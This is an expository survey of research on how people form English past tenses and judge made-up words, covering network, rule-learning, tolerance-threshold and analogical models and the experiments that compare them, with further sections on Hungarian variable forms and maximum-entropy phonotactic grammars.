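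Some verbs sound the same but have different past tenses, so a network whose only input is a verb's sound cannot get them all right. "Ring" becomes "rang" and "wring" becomes "wrung", while "lie" becomes "lied" or "lay" depending on its meaning. In baseball, a batter "flied out" rather than "flew out", because the verb comes from the noun "fly", a ball hit high in the air. Adding meaning to the input would separate these pairs, but Pinker and Prince argue that meaning does not decide the past tense. "Come" keeps its irregular past in every sense, and so does "overcome", whereas verbs made from nouns are regular. The network's input would have to identify the word and show whether it came from a noun. This also matters for made-up verbs, since someone who took "to spling" to mean "to fit with splings" would have a reason to say "splinged" regardless of how the verb sounds.

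Finally, Pinker and Prince point out that the choice between /t/, /d/ and /əd/ in the regular past tense also occurs in adjectives like "hooked", "horned" and "one-handed", and that the English plural varies between /s/, /z/ and /əz/ in much the same way. They conclude that speakers learn a general fact about English sounds. A network that learns only past tenses cannot apply what it learns to other endings, whatever its design.

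### One rule and a memory

Pinker and Prince did not want to explain everything with rules. Some linguists had proposed rules for irregular verbs too, such as changing "i" to "a" between a group of consonants and "ng", as in "spring" and "sprang". But this rule wrongly covers "bring" and "fling", and it misses "begin" and "swim", whose "i" does change to "a". Irregular verbs of one type resemble each other but have no single property in common.

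People are more likely to extend these patterns to a made-up verb if it resembles real verbs that follow them. In a 1983 experiment by Bybee and Moder, 44% of participants changed "spling" to "splung", 24% changed "shink" to "shunk", and only 7% changed "sid" to "sud". Of the three, "spling" is the most like "string", "sling" and "cling".

According to the rules-plus-memory account, a speaker who needs a past tense first searches memory. If the speaker finds an irregular form, such as "went", they use it and do not apply the rule. Otherwise, they add "-ed" to the verb, whatever it sounds like. The memory works somewhat like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, because words with similar sounds overlap in it. "Spling" is not in memory, but "string" and "cling" are, and together they can suggest "splung".

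Evidence from English compounds also suggests that regular and irregular forms have different sources. People accept "mice-infested" but not "rats-infested". This may be because speakers store "mice" as a word they can use to build compounds, while a rule forms "rats" only at a later stage.

Both accounts predict that people will change the vowel of a made-up verb more often if it resembles known irregular verbs. They disagree about regular forms. In a single network, "-ed" also spreads by resemblance, so the network should have trouble adding it to a verb that sounds unlike any verb it was trained on, whereas people who have a rule should add it without difficulty. In the strictest version of the rules-plus-memory account, resemblance to regular verbs makes no difference. In a weaker version, speakers may also remember some regular forms, which could help a little with similar verbs, but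 the rule should still work when they remember no similar verb.

### Sixty nonce verbs

Prasada and Pinker tested this prediction with 60 made-up verbs. Half resembled irregular verbs to three different degrees, with ten verbs at each. "Spling" follows the pattern of "string" and "cling" closely, "ning" less closely, and "nist" hardly at all. The other half resembled regular verbs to three different degrees. "Plip" rhymes with "clip", "trip" and many others. "Smaig" combines sounds in ways that no English verb does, and "ploamph" also breaks the rules for which sounds can go together in English.

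Prasada and Pinker collected ratings of verb stems as well as past tenses, because a verb like "ploamph" sounds bad even without an ending, so a low rating for "ploamphed" would not show that people have trouble with the past tense. In the first experiment, 20 people rated sentences such as "John likes to ploamph" and "Yesterday, John ploamphed" from 1 to 7. In the second, 22 people first rated how likely each past tense was, then rated the stems. In the third, 24 people read a definition of each verb, such as "to slide from side to side" for "cleef", and wrote the missing form in a sentence. They could add alternatives on a second pass.

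For the irregular-sounding verbs, resemblance mattered, as both accounts predict. People gave an average of 5.9 non-regular forms for the ten verbs like "spling", 4.6 for those like "ning" and 3.7 for those like "nist". Ratings of the vowel changes fell in the same order. But people still favored the regular ending, giving more regular than non-regular forms for all but four of the 60 verbs.

For the remaining verbs, people supplied the regular form almost every time. Prasada and Pinker also trained a copy of the 1986 network on 422 real verbs and gave it the same made-up verbs. They repeated the test with a network trained only on regular verbs, and with one trained only to repeat the stem. The table shows how many of the ten verbs in each group got a regular past tense. The last column shows how many were repeated correctly.

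| Nonce verbs | People | Network, all verbs | Network, regular verbs only | Network, repeating the stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like "plip" | 9.5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| like "smaig" | 9.2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| like "ploamph" | 8.9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The small decline in people's answers was not statistically significant, while the network produced almost no regular forms for the unusual stems. Its other answers included "freezled" for "frilg" and "bro" for "ploanth". Competition from irregular verbs can't be the main reason, because removing them from the training set barely helped. The network could also repeat nearly all of the unusual stems, so the stems themselves were not the problem.

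The evidence that resemblance has no effect on people's regular forms is weaker. People rated the regular past tenses of stranger verbs lower, but they rated the stems lower too. Once Prasada and Pinker adjusted for the stem ratings, distance from regular verbs had no significant effect, while distance from irregular verbs still did. In the third experiment, however, average stem ratings fell from 5.7 for verbs like "plip" to 3.8 for verbs like "ploamph", but stayed between 5.1 and 5.6 for all the irregular-sounding groups. The verbs least like regular verbs therefore also sounded oddest, so adjusting for oddness could easily hide an effect of resemblance. Prasada and Pinker acknowledge that they can't rule out a small effect, and later experiments with more ordinary-sounding verbs found that people's ratings of regular forms are graded too.

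The network was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it had learned 422 verbs, while an adult knows thousands. Prasada and Pinker doubted that more verbs would help, since no real English verb sounds like "ploamph". They also attributed part of the failure to how the network coded the ends of words, which made a final sound easier to reproduce than the same sound before "-ed". Their results are therefore strong evidence against the 1986 network as a model of adults, but they do not show that every single-network model would fail in the same way.

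English is also awkward for testing whether people have a default rule, because "-ed" is both the ending they fall back on and the one most verbs take. A network might extend it widely just because it is common. Arabic separates the default from the most common pattern, since most nouns form their plural by a change within the word, while names and many borrowed words take an ending. The German plural "-s" allows a similar test because it applies to few nouns but is the default, according to supporters of the rules-plus-memory account.

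## Predicting the answer: graded rules, a productivity threshold and analogy

Pinker, Prince and their opponents argued mostly over broad predictions, such as whether people would still add "-ed" to a verb as odd as "ploamph". Judging a network requires more precise predictions. If 80% of people say "rifed" and a network gives it a probability of 0.95, we can't easily tell whether that is a good match without working out how close a simpler learner would come with the same vocabulary.

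Linguists have three explicit models for predicting how sound patterns extend to made-up words. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes wrote a program that learns many overlapping rules and scores each one. Charles Yang proposed a limit on how many exceptions a productive rule can have. The Generalized Context Model compares a new word with all the words it has stored, without using rules.

### Rules learned from pairs of verbs

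Albright and Hayes, in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (2002), describe a program that learns from pairs of present and past tenses. From "miss" and "missed" it makes a rule that adds /t/ after "miss" and covers only that verb. It makes a similar rule from "press" and "pressed". Because both rules make the same change, the program combines them into a new rule by comparing the sounds before the change, starting from the end of the word. Both verbs end in /s/, so the new rule keeps the /s/. The vowels differ but share several properties, which the rule also keeps. The rule allows any sounds before the vowel.

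When the program reaches "laugh", which doesn't end in /s/, it forms a broader rule that adds /t/ after any voiceless fricative (/f/, /s/, "sh" or the "th" of "bath"). This is called "minimal generalization" because each comparison removes only the details that the two words don't share. The program keeps the narrow rules as well as the broad ones. It learns irregular patterns the same way, so comparing "fling" and "cling" produces a rule that changes the vowel of "fling" to that of "flung" before "ng".

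Adding /d/ to "need" would give "needd", which English doesn't allow. The program starts with a list of impossible sound sequences, so it can infer that a vowel separates the two /d/ sounds and count "needed" as a success for the rule that adds /d/. It also tries adding /d/ where its examples have only /t/, and infers that /d/ becomes /t/ after a voiceless consonant. With these two repairs, the single rule "add /d/ to anything" covers every regular verb. Albright and Hayes defend the list because infants seem to know which sequences their language allows long before they learn alternations, but it is still an advantage that neural networks usually don't have.

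To score a rule, the program counts the known verbs that the rule could apply to (its scope) and the verbs for which it gives the correct past tense (its hits). Hits divided by scope is the rule's reliability. Because a good record on a few verbs could be luck, the program then lowers the figure:

adjusted rate = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

confidence = adjusted rate − z × √(adjusted rate × (1 − adjusted rate) / scope)

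The value of z sets how heavily the program penalises small samples. A commonly used value is about 0.7. With that value, a rule that is right for 19 verbs out of 20 has an adjusted rate of 0.929 and a confidence of 0.89. A rule that is right for 950 out of 1,000 has a confidence of 0.945, although both are right 95% of the time. Hayes (2000), in *A Phonologist's View of the Past Tense Controversy*, gives a more extreme example, in which a rule that is right for all 1,000 of its verbs has a confidence of 0.999, while a rule that is right for all five of its verbs has a confidence of 0.825, which is lower than that of the rule that is right for 19 out of 20.

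Several rules usually apply to a new verb. For "gleed", one rule adds a syllable after /t/ or /d/, as in "needed", and gives "gleeded". Another changes the vowel between /l/ or /r/ and /d/, as in "bred", and gives "gled". The program ranks the two forms by the confidence of the best rule that produces each.

An island of reliability is a set of similar-sounding words for which one change works unusually well. Every English verb that ends in a voiceless fricative is regular, so the made-up verbs "blafe" and "wiss" belong to an island for "-ed". "Gude" belongs to no such island, so "guded" relies on broader rules with more exceptions. If people learn the way the program does, "blafed" should sound better to them than "guded". In the strict form of the rules-plus-memory account, a single rule produces both, so they should sound equally good after adjusting for how odd the verbs themselves sound.

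A broad rule can also look reliable because of successes that belong to a narrower rule. Albright and Hayes give an example with 600 verbs, in which the rule adding /t/ after stops and fricatives is right for 300 verbs out of 360. This rule can cover verbs like "hug", which end in a voiced consonant, because a repair turns the /t/ into /d/. Some speakers also say "burnt", with a /t/ after a consonant that would normally call for /d/. If the program learns "burnt", it can form a rule that adds /t/ after any consonant. That rule is right for 301 verbs out of 511, or 59%, which would make "prant" a reasonable past tense for "pran". But 300 of those successes belong to the narrower rule, and outside it the broad rule is right for only 1 verb in 151. The program can check for this and lower the broad rule's score. However, people gave forms like "prant" surprisingly high ratings when Albright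 and Hayes tested them, and the program matched those ratings best with the check turned off. They suspect that Americans rate forms like "burnt" higher because they sound literary.

### A limit on exceptions

Yang's question is when a child should treat a pattern as a rule at all. His answer, the Tolerance Principle, is that a rule is productive if the number of exceptions is no greater than

N / ln N

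where N is the number of words the learner knows that the rule could apply to, and ln is the natural logarithm. Albright and Hayes trained their program on 4,253 English verbs, of which 218 are irregular according to Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*. The natural logarithm of 4,253 is about 8.36, so the limit is about 509 exceptions, and "-ed" passes easily. The limit is more generous for small vocabularies. A rule over ten words can have four exceptions (40%), while a rule over 1,000 words can have 144 (14%).

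The formula comes from an argument about time. Suppose a speaker with a rule first searches a list of exceptions, most common first, and applies the rule only after reaching the end. Every exception then delays every regular word. The alternative is to have no rule and list all the words. If the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, the average searches take this many steps:

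full list: N / H(N)

rule with e exceptions: (e / N) × (e / H(e)) + (1 − e / N) × e

H(N) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, which is close to ln N for large N. For the 4,253 verbs, a full list takes about 476 steps on average, and a rule with 218 exceptions takes about 209. The rule is faster, so the learner should adopt it. The two take equal time when the number of exceptions is approximately N / ln N.

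Many psychologists doubt that people search memory one word at a time. Yang cites experiments in which the time people take to recognise a word depends on its frequency rank, as it would if they were searching an ordered list. The formula also treats each exception as a word of average frequency, though irregular verbs are among the most common verbs in English. Even someone who doubts the search can test N / ln N as a prediction of what learners do.

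The choice of N can decide whether a pattern counts as productive. Among verbs that rhyme with "sing", seven change to "-ung" ("cling", "fling", "sling", "sting", "string", "swing" and "wring"), three change to "-ang", and "bring" becomes "brought". For a learner who knows only these 11 verbs, the "-ung" pattern has four exceptions, which is under the limit of 4.6, so it is productive. Once the learner hears "pinged", there are five exceptions among 12 verbs, which is over the new limit of 4.8, so the pattern is no longer productive. Yang replies that N should be the vocabulary of a particular child at a particular age, estimated from what children hear, and that the principle correctly predicts a sudden change of behavior. This prediction is testable in principle, but few studies measure a child's vocabulary to within one verb.

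Adele Goldberg, a linguist who favors accounts based on stored examples, objects that the principle requires too much evidence. If a child knows 100 words of some type, at least 79 of them have to follow a pattern before the child can extend it, and people often seem to generalise from far fewer. Yang answers that children start with small vocabularies, where a smaller share of the words has to follow the pattern, such as six out of ten.

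The principle has the most difficulty explaining frequency matching. If 70 out of 100 nouns change their last consonant, the 30 exceptions exceed the limit of 21, so there should be no productive rule, yet adults typically change about 70% of new nouns. Yang's answer is that adults and children behave differently. Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport taught children and adults an invented language with nine nouns, for which the limit is 4.1 exceptions. Children who heard four exceptions nearly always used the regular ending on new nouns, and children who heard six used it far less. Adults roughly matched the frequencies they had heard in both cases. Yang also notes that children hardly ever extend irregular patterns, which fits Berko's results for "bing". The principle may therefore explain how children settle on a rule better than it explains what adults do in a wug test. This limits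 its use for scoring networks, since most of the human data for that come from adults.

### Resemblance to every known word

Robert Nosofsky, a psychologist, developed the Generalized Context Model in the 1980s to explain how people sort things into categories. For past tenses, the categories are groups of verbs, such as those that change like "drive" and "drove" and those that add "-ed". The model first measures the distance d between the new verb and each known verb. The simplest measure is the number of sounds one would have to change, add or remove to turn one into the other. More refined versions count a change from /f/ to /p/ as smaller than one from /f/ to /b/, because /f/ and /p/ are both voiceless. Distance then becomes similarity:

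similarity = e^(−(d / s)^p)

The value of s controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and p (1 or 2) controls the shape of the fall. A category's score is the new verb's total similarity to the verbs in that category, divided by its total similarity to all the verbs.

Here is a small example for the made-up verb "splive", with invented distances, s = 0.3 and p = 1:

| Known verb | Past tense | Distance from "splive" | Similarity |
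|---|---|---|---|
| strive | strove | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| stride | strode | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| hive | hived | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| sign | signed | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The two irregular verbs have a total similarity of 0.50 and the two regular verbs 0.19, so "splove" scores 73% and "splived" 27%. If we add 20 more regular verbs as distant as "sign", each contributes only 0.05, but together they bring "splove" down to 30%. Raising s to 0.9 gives distant verbs more weight, and "splove" falls further, to 13%. The value of s therefore determines whether a few similar verbs can outweigh many distant ones.

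Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy*, used real English verbs to score "splive" with both kinds of learner. On a scale where 1 is fully regular, the Generalized Context Model gave 0.57 and the rule learner gave 0.73. The rule learner's score is the confidence of the best regular rule divided by the combined confidence of the best regular and irregular rules. People chose "splived" 42% of the time, so both learners overestimated how often people would choose the regular form. One verb isn't enough to choose between the learners, but a few hundred can show which one makes smaller errors. Researchers have since used both to explain the choices of a large language model.

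### The experiments of 2003

Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, tested whether regular past tenses are graded. Odd-sounding verbs had made Prasada and Pinker's results hard to interpret, so Albright and Hayes used made-up verbs that people had already judged to sound ordinary.

They used the rule learner to choose the verbs. Starting with a large set of possible one-syllable words, they picked ones for which the program made very different predictions. Their 2002 paper, which describes the same experiments, lists 41 verbs in four groups:

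| Island of reliability | Number of verbs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| for the regular form only | 10 | blafe, nace, wiss |
| for an irregular form only | 11 | fleep, gleed, spling |
| for both | 10 | bize, rife, stip |
| for neither | 10 | gude, nung, shilk |

Later papers give higher totals for the made-up verbs. Corkery and colleagues count 59 and mention additional ones that resemble "burn" and "spell" or a single irregular verb. Kirov and Cotterell give 74. The correlations Albright and Hayes report in 2002 are for the 41 verbs.

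In the first experiment, people heard each verb in a short dialogue and completed a sentence with its past tense. For "rife", most said "rifed" and a few said "rofe" or something else. In the second experiment, people produced a past tense and then rated two or three possible forms from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). For "scride", the forms were "scrided", "scrode" and "scrid".

People strongly preferred regular forms overall. The irregular forms they liked were mostly ones that fit a group of real verbs, such as "splung". Surprisingly, they also rated regular forms higher for verbs on a regular island than for verbs off one. Across the 41 verbs, the rule learner's scores for regular forms correlated at 0.75 with people's ratings and at 0.70 with the share of people who produced each form. For irregular forms, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.33. Albright and Hayes calculated these separately because,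 if the two kinds of form were combined, a model could seem to do well just by scoring every regular form above every irregular one.

People might rate "splinged" low only because "splung" sounds so good, and the regular rule could still be the same for all verbs. Albright and Hayes tested this and found that such competition could not explain all of the difference in ratings between regular forms. The remaining difference is evidence against a single rule that ignores how a verb sounds.

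Their rule learner also does well on the words that the 1986 network failed on. It gives the correct regular past tense for "ploamph" and for "out-Bach", a verb made from the composer's name. Some people pronounce "Bach" with a final consonant that English doesn't have, but the consonant shares properties with /f/ and /k/, so a broad rule covers it.

They also built a purely analogical learner. It could not pick out patterns that depend on an abstract property of the word, such as ending in any voiceless fricative, because it counted resemblance anywhere in the word. It also sometimes favored an implausible past tense because of one very similar verb. They concluded that people extend patterns by using many rules with different strengths.

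The rule learner had some advantages in this comparison. Albright and Hayes chose the verbs to spread out its predictions, not the analogical learner's, and they turned off the check on broad rules after seeing people's ratings. Its fit also depends on the measure. When Corkery and colleagues scored it again, its correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.14, for how often people produced irregular forms, to 0.71, for ratings of regular forms. Even so, it did better than a sequence-to-sequence network from 2018 on six of eight measures.

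### How the other camps answered

Supporters of rules plus memory can accept graded regular forms if, like Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman in 2002, they adopt the weaker version of their account, in which people also remember some regular forms. Memories of "missed", "kissed" and "hissed" could then make "wissed" sound especially good. People process common regular past tenses faster than rare ones, which is independent evidence that they store some of these forms. But the weaker version is much harder to distinguish from rival accounts, because their predictions can differ only for very strange verbs.

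Eddington (2000) defended analogy in *Analogy and the dual-route model of morphology*, reporting that two analogical models could reproduce Prasada and Pinker's results without any rule. Albright and Hayes (2003) tried a well-known analogical model, Royal Skousen's, and could not find settings that made it fit their own data. This leaves open whether analogy fails in general or only in the versions they tried.

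Analogy also predicts graded regular forms, without any special assumption. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2018), in *Children's Acquisition of the English Past‐Tense*, argue for analogy from the past tenses that children produce for made-up verbs. In earlier studies, which only collected ratings from children, those aged nine and ten rated regular forms higher for verbs that resembled real regular verbs, but those aged six and seven showed no clear effect. Blything and colleagues point out that rating a word is an unusual task for a young child, and that the errors researchers want to explain, such as "comed", happen in speech. Similarity effects count against a uniform "-ed" rule, but they can't show that children use analogy, because Albright and Hayes's graded rules predict them too.

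### Rules against analogy on hundreds of verbs

A larger test favored analogy. In *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English* (2014), Rácz, Beckner and colleagues asked 111 people online to choose between a regular and an irregular past tense for 316 made-up verbs of five irregular types. They excluded nine people who failed a vocabulary check. The table gives the share of regular choices and the rank correlation between people's choices and each learner's predictions.

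| Type | Example | Regular choices (%) | Analogy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drove | skride, skrode | 52 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| sang | sking, skang | 58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| kept | skeep, skept | 59 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| burnt | skurn, skurnt | 67 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| cut | skast, skast | 83 | 0.18 | −0.19 |
| all | | | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The low rate of regular choices for most types is partly due to the task, since one of the two buttons always showed an irregular form. When people in Albright and Hayes's experiments came up with the past tense themselves, nearly everyone used "-ed", and "chind" was the only verb for which they produced an irregular form more often than the regular one.

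Two groups of verbs show why neither learner was better for every verb. "Vurt" and "slurt" resemble only one irregular verb that stays the same in the past, "hurt". The rule learner gave that one example very little weight and predicted too many regular answers, while the Generalized Context Model came closer. "Quine" and "sline" also have one close irregular relative, "shine", but people mostly chose "quined" and "slined". Here the rule learner did better, because "line", "mine" and "whine" are all regular and count against any rule based on "shone". So people sometimes base their answer on a single word, which Albright and Hayes had considered a fault in analogical models, but seem to do so less when other similar words follow a different pattern.

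In 2020, Rácz and colleagues tested how well the two learners predicted people's choices on 256 made-up verbs. The rule learner scored 0.59 and the analogical learner 0.58 on a concordance index, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Both scores were low, partly because people disagree so much with each other. Although the scores were close, each learner accounted for some choices that the other did not.

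Rácz and colleagues then had people play a word game with an automated partner. The partner used "-ed" more often than the player had, less often, or equally often, and it also varied in which verbs it made regular. Afterwards, the players' choices had moved towards the partner's, both in how often they used "-ed" and in which sorts of verbs they used it with. A single default rule that became stronger or weaker would have affected all verbs equally, so it cannot explain the change in which sorts of verbs received "-ed".

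To model the change, Rácz and colleagues added the verbs each player had seen to the learners' vocabularies. The analogical learner's index rose from 0.60 to 0.68, while the rule learner's rose only from 0.61 to 0.63. The best overall prediction combined the original rules with the updated analogies. Perhaps people have fairly stable rules but also remember words they have just heard. However, the result depends on how the rule learner updates its rules. It relearned them with the new verbs included, which could shift the scores of many verbs at once. A version that adjusted its old rules gradually might have matched the players better. Rácz and colleagues also assumed that a made-up verb heard once in a game counts as much as a real verb known since childhood.

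### Three variable patterns in Hungarian

The English past tense is a narrow basis for choosing between learners because one ending dominates. Rácz, Rebrus and Tóth (2024), in *Evaluating an ensemble model of linguistic categorization on three variable morphological patterns*, compared learners on Hungarian forms that vary even among real words. "I play" can be "játszok" or "játszom". "They flow" can be "áramlanak" or "áramolnak", depending on where the speaker puts a vowel to break up the consonants. "In the hotel" can be "hotelben" or "hotelban", which involves the vowel harmony that Hayes and Londe tested.

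For each pattern, 25 to 35 people had chosen between two forms of each of 162 made-up words. Rácz and colleagues trained three learners on words from a large web corpus and combined their predictions. They then removed one learner at a time to see how much worse the combined predictions became. The table gives chi-squared statistics, and larger values mean the predictions worsened more.

| Pattern | Loss without analogy | Loss without rules |
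|---|---|---|
| I play (-k or -m) | 23.6 | 123.6 |
| they flow (place of the vowel) | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| in the hotel (vowel harmony) | 149.5 | 0.3 |

The third learner used only a fixed number of the most similar words, between one and 15. Leaving it out made no significant difference for any pattern. If people answered a wug test by thinking of one rhyming word and copying it, this learner would have predicted their answers better. But the test words were poorly suited to detecting such copying, because the experimenters had removed any that were very close to real words.

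Rules were most useful for the choice between "-k" and "-m", and useless for vowel harmony. Albright and Hayes had warned in 2002 that their learner would do badly on vowel harmony, because it compares sounds outward from the ending and cannot skip the consonants between vowels. The version in the Hungarian study was even weaker, since it matched whole sounds and could not group them by shared properties. The analogical learner did best on harmony with a measure that ignored the order of sounds and counted how many two words had in common, so the consonants between the vowels did not block the comparison. A rule learner that could compare vowels directly might do as well.

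Rácz and colleagues also used the same set of people's answers to choose each learner's settings and to compare the learners, which makes the fits look better than they would on new words. A network tuned on one set of made-up words and scored on another would be at a disadvantage in a comparison with those fits. A fair comparison would train the rule learner, the analogical learner and the network on the same words, and choose their settings using a separate set of people's answers from those used to compare them.

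## Testing which made-up words sound possible

Prasada and Pinker had to find out how odd "ploamph" sounded before they could interpret a low rating for "ploamphed". In many experiments, people hear or read a made-up word and judge only whether it could be a word of their language, without having to inflect it. Researchers can then compare these judgments with the probability that a model gives to the same string of sounds.

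In 1965, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle sorted strings of English sounds into three kinds: words, such as "brick"; non-words that could be words, such as "blick"; and non-words that could not, such as "bnick". As with Berko's "gutches", memory alone can't explain why English speakers accept "blick" and reject "bnick".

A rule can fit every existing word and still be wrong about made-up ones. Hayes and Wilson (2008), in *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning*, repeat an example from Chomsky and Halle, in which a learner decides that any consonant between an initial "b" and "ick" must be "r". This rule fits the existing words and correctly excludes "bnick", but it also wrongly excludes "blick". A rule that allows only "l" or "r" between an initial stop (a sound like /b/ or /k/) and a vowel correctly excludes "bnick" and allows "blick".

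### Judgments by degree

According to Olejarczuk and Kapatsinski (2016), people's judgments tend to fall on a continuum rather than into three categories, with "blick" sounding best, followed by "dwick", "bnick" and then "lbick". This order partly follows how many real words begin with each pair of consonants. In the word list that Hayes and Wilson used, 213 words begin with "bl", 17 with "dw" and none with "bn" or "lb".

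A rating scale lets people give in-between answers, but yes-or-no questions also produce a continuum when researchers pool the answers. Coleman and Pierrehumbert (1997), in *Stochastic phonological grammars and acceptability*, analysed an experiment in which six people heard each made-up word twice and pressed one of two buttons, so a word could get up to 12 votes against it. The words came in pairs that differed in one onset (the consonants before a syllable's vowel) or one rhyme (the rest of the syllable), and one word in each pair had an onset or rhyme found in no English word. That word got more votes against it than its partner in 61 of the 75 pairs.

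Comparisons between pairs were less predictable. "Mrupation" did better than "spletisack", though no English word begins with "mr". "Finkslup" breaks no restriction, but all 12 votes went against it.

To explain this, Coleman and Pierrehumbert used 48,580 dictionary entries to estimate how common each onset and rhyme is, then multiplied these probabilities to get the probability of the whole word. The logarithm of the whole word's probability predicted the votes better than the probability of its worst part did, while the probability of its best part did not predict them. They concluded that common parts, such as the end of "mrupation", partly make up for a bad one. This is evidence against theories in which the worst violation alone determines whether a word sounds possible, though both scores predicted the votes and six listeners are a small sample for choosing between them.

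"Mrupation" might also sound good because it resembles particular words, such as "occupation". In a 1986 experiment by Ohala and Ohala, people rated made-up words that broke the same number of restrictions, and they preferred the ones that were closer to real words. Todd Bailey and Ulrike Hahn found in 2001 that sound sequences and resemblance to known words both affect how wordlike a made-up word seems. They measured resemblance much as the Generalized Context Model does for past tenses. The two influences are hard to separate because a word made of common sequences usually resembles many real words too.

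### A grammar of weighted penalties

Hayes and Wilson's model consists of constraints, each with a weight. A made-up word gets a penalty for every constraint it breaks, and its probability falls as the penalties add up:

score = sum of (weight × number of violations)

probability = e^(−score) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−score) over all possible words. It is the same for every word, so it cancels when we compare the probabilities of two words. The model is called "maximum entropy" because of a theorem: the weights that make the known words most probable also leave the model as random as possible in other respects.

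The grammar that Hayes and Wilson report for English onsets has 23 constraints. "Bl" breaks none of them, so its score is 0 and e^(−score) is 1. "Bn" breaks three:

- only "s" can come before a nasal, stop or fricative (weight 5.91)
- only "l" and "r" can follow a consonant made with the lips (4.96)
- only "l" and "r" can follow a voiced stop or fricative (2.97)

The total is 13.84, and e^(−13.84) is about one in a million. "Blick" and "bnick" are otherwise identical, so the grammar makes "blick" about a million times as probable as "bnick".

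People's judgments differ by far less than a factor of a million, so Hayes and Wilson divide the score by a number T before comparing it with the judgments. A T of 7.4 fit their data best, giving "bl" a predicted rating of 1 and "bn" a rating of 0.15. The "dw" in "dwick" breaks only the third constraint and gets an intermediate rating of 0.67. A neural network's probabilities for made-up words may need similar rescaling, or they will look far more extreme than people's judgments even if they rank the words correctly.

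The program must find both the constraints and their weights. It starts with a list of real onsets, the number of words that have each one, and a table of sound properties such as voicing. It gets no list of impossible onsets. (By contrast, *Learning Phonotactics from Linguistic Informants* (2024) describes a learner that chooses made-up words and receives a judgment on each.) The program picks from about 3.5 million possible constraints, choosing ones that real onsets break much less often than the current grammar predicts and favoring short, general ones. After each choice it adjusts all the weights, raising a weight if the grammar still predicts more violations than the real words contain. The preference for general constraints keeps "blick" acceptable, because a grammar with enough narrow constraints could ban every onset missing from the list.

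Z can be infinite if words can be any length. If a syllable like "ba" breaks no constraint, "baba" and "bababa" may not break any either, and then infinitely many words have the top value of 1. *Long words in maximum entropy phonotactic grammars* (Daland, 2016) shows that these grammars therefore do not always define proper probabilities, and that a penalty on length can solve this. Hayes and Wilson avoided the problem by considering only words no longer than the longest one in the training data.

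Hayes and Wilson tested the grammar on the results of a 1966 experiment by Robert Scholes, in which 33 seventh-graders judged whether each of 66 made-up words was likely to be usable in English. The table compares the share of "yes" answers with the predictions of six models. The last column shows the correlation after Hayes and Wilson added the analogical model's predictions to those of each of the other models.

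| Model | Correlation | Rank correlation | Correlation with analogy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned constraints | 0.946 | 0.889 | 0.947 |
| Constraints written by linguists, learned weights | 0.936 | 0.869 | 0.939 |
| Coleman and Pierrehumbert's onset probabilities | 0.893 | 0.796 | 0.923 |
| Learned constraints without sound properties | 0.885 | 0.757 | 0.916 |
| Short sequences of phonemes | 0.877 | 0.761 | 0.901 |
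| Analogy alone | 0.833 | 0.818 | |

The learned grammar did best even though Hayes and Wilson report the worst of its ten runs. Many of the predictions lie near the ends of the scale, so a model can get a high ordinary correlation just by separating clearly good onsets from clearly bad ones. On the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to this, the analogy model ranks third instead of last.

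Adding analogy barely helped the models that had sound properties but did help the three that lacked them. Perhaps analogy mostly supplied the same information as the properties, namely that "bn" is more like "sn" than like "lb". These results don't settle how much whole words matter, because Scholes deliberately kept the rest of each word bland and the analogical model compared only onsets. A word like "mrupation" therefore could not benefit from resembling "occupation".

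### Onsets that no English word has

Neither "bn" nor "lb" begins an English word, so it is not obvious why English speakers should prefer one to the other. One explanation is sonority, a property of sounds that roughly follows their loudness. Stops such as /b/ have the least, nasals such as /n/ have more, and /l/ and /r/ have more still. *Language Universals Engage Broca's Area* explains that languages favor syllables that begin with a steep rise in sonority towards the vowel. "Blif" has a large rise and "bnif" a smaller one, while "bdif" stays level and "lbif" falls. Syllables of these types become rarer across languages in that order.

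Berent, Steriade and colleagues (2007), in *What we know about what we have never heard*, played words of this kind to English speakers. The listeners often heard "lbif" as the two-syllable "lebif", but made this mistake less often with "bdif". Berent and colleagues interpreted the extra vowel as a repair, which listeners make more often when an onset is worse. Since English has neither onset, they argued that the preference does not come from the vocabulary and may belong to every speaker's grammar.

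However, listeners may mishear a word without disliking it. The beginning of "lbif" may sound more like "leb" than the beginning of "bdif" sounds like "bed". Berent and colleagues answered that Russian speakers, whose language has onsets like "lb", mostly heard them correctly. That shows that experience matters, but some onsets may still be harder to hear for people who lack it. Davidson and Shaw, in *Sources of illusion in consonant cluster perception*, looked for other causes by also testing whether English listeners notice a missing or altered first consonant, or an extra vowel before the cluster.

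Daland, Hayes and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining sonority projection effects*, confirmed that the preference also appears when people judge words instead of identifying them. They then tested whether existing models could predict it from English words alone. Some could, without a built-in principle about sonority. A successful model needed sound properties that let it group sounds of similar sonority, and information about where syllables begin and end.

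The published weights of Hayes and Wilson's 2008 grammar show how this can happen. Added up for the four onsets, they give the same order as the sonority scale:

| Onset | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bl | none | 0 |
| bn | 5.91 + 4.96 + 2.97 | 13.84 |
| bd | 5.91 + 5.37 + 4.96 + 2.97 | 19.21 |
| lb | 6.66 + 5.91 + 5.37 + 4.40 | 22.34 |

The largest penalty for "lb" comes from a constraint that a nasal, "l", "r" or a glide such as "w" can only be the last consonant of an onset. English words support this constraint because "pl", "br" and "sn" are common while "lp", "rb" and "ns" never begin a word. The program learned it for the whole class of sounds, so it also applies to "lb". Without sound properties, a learner couldn't distinguish "bn" from "lb", because both have a count of zero as onsets. A learner without syllables might even find "lb" acceptable, because it occurs in "elbow"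 and "album".

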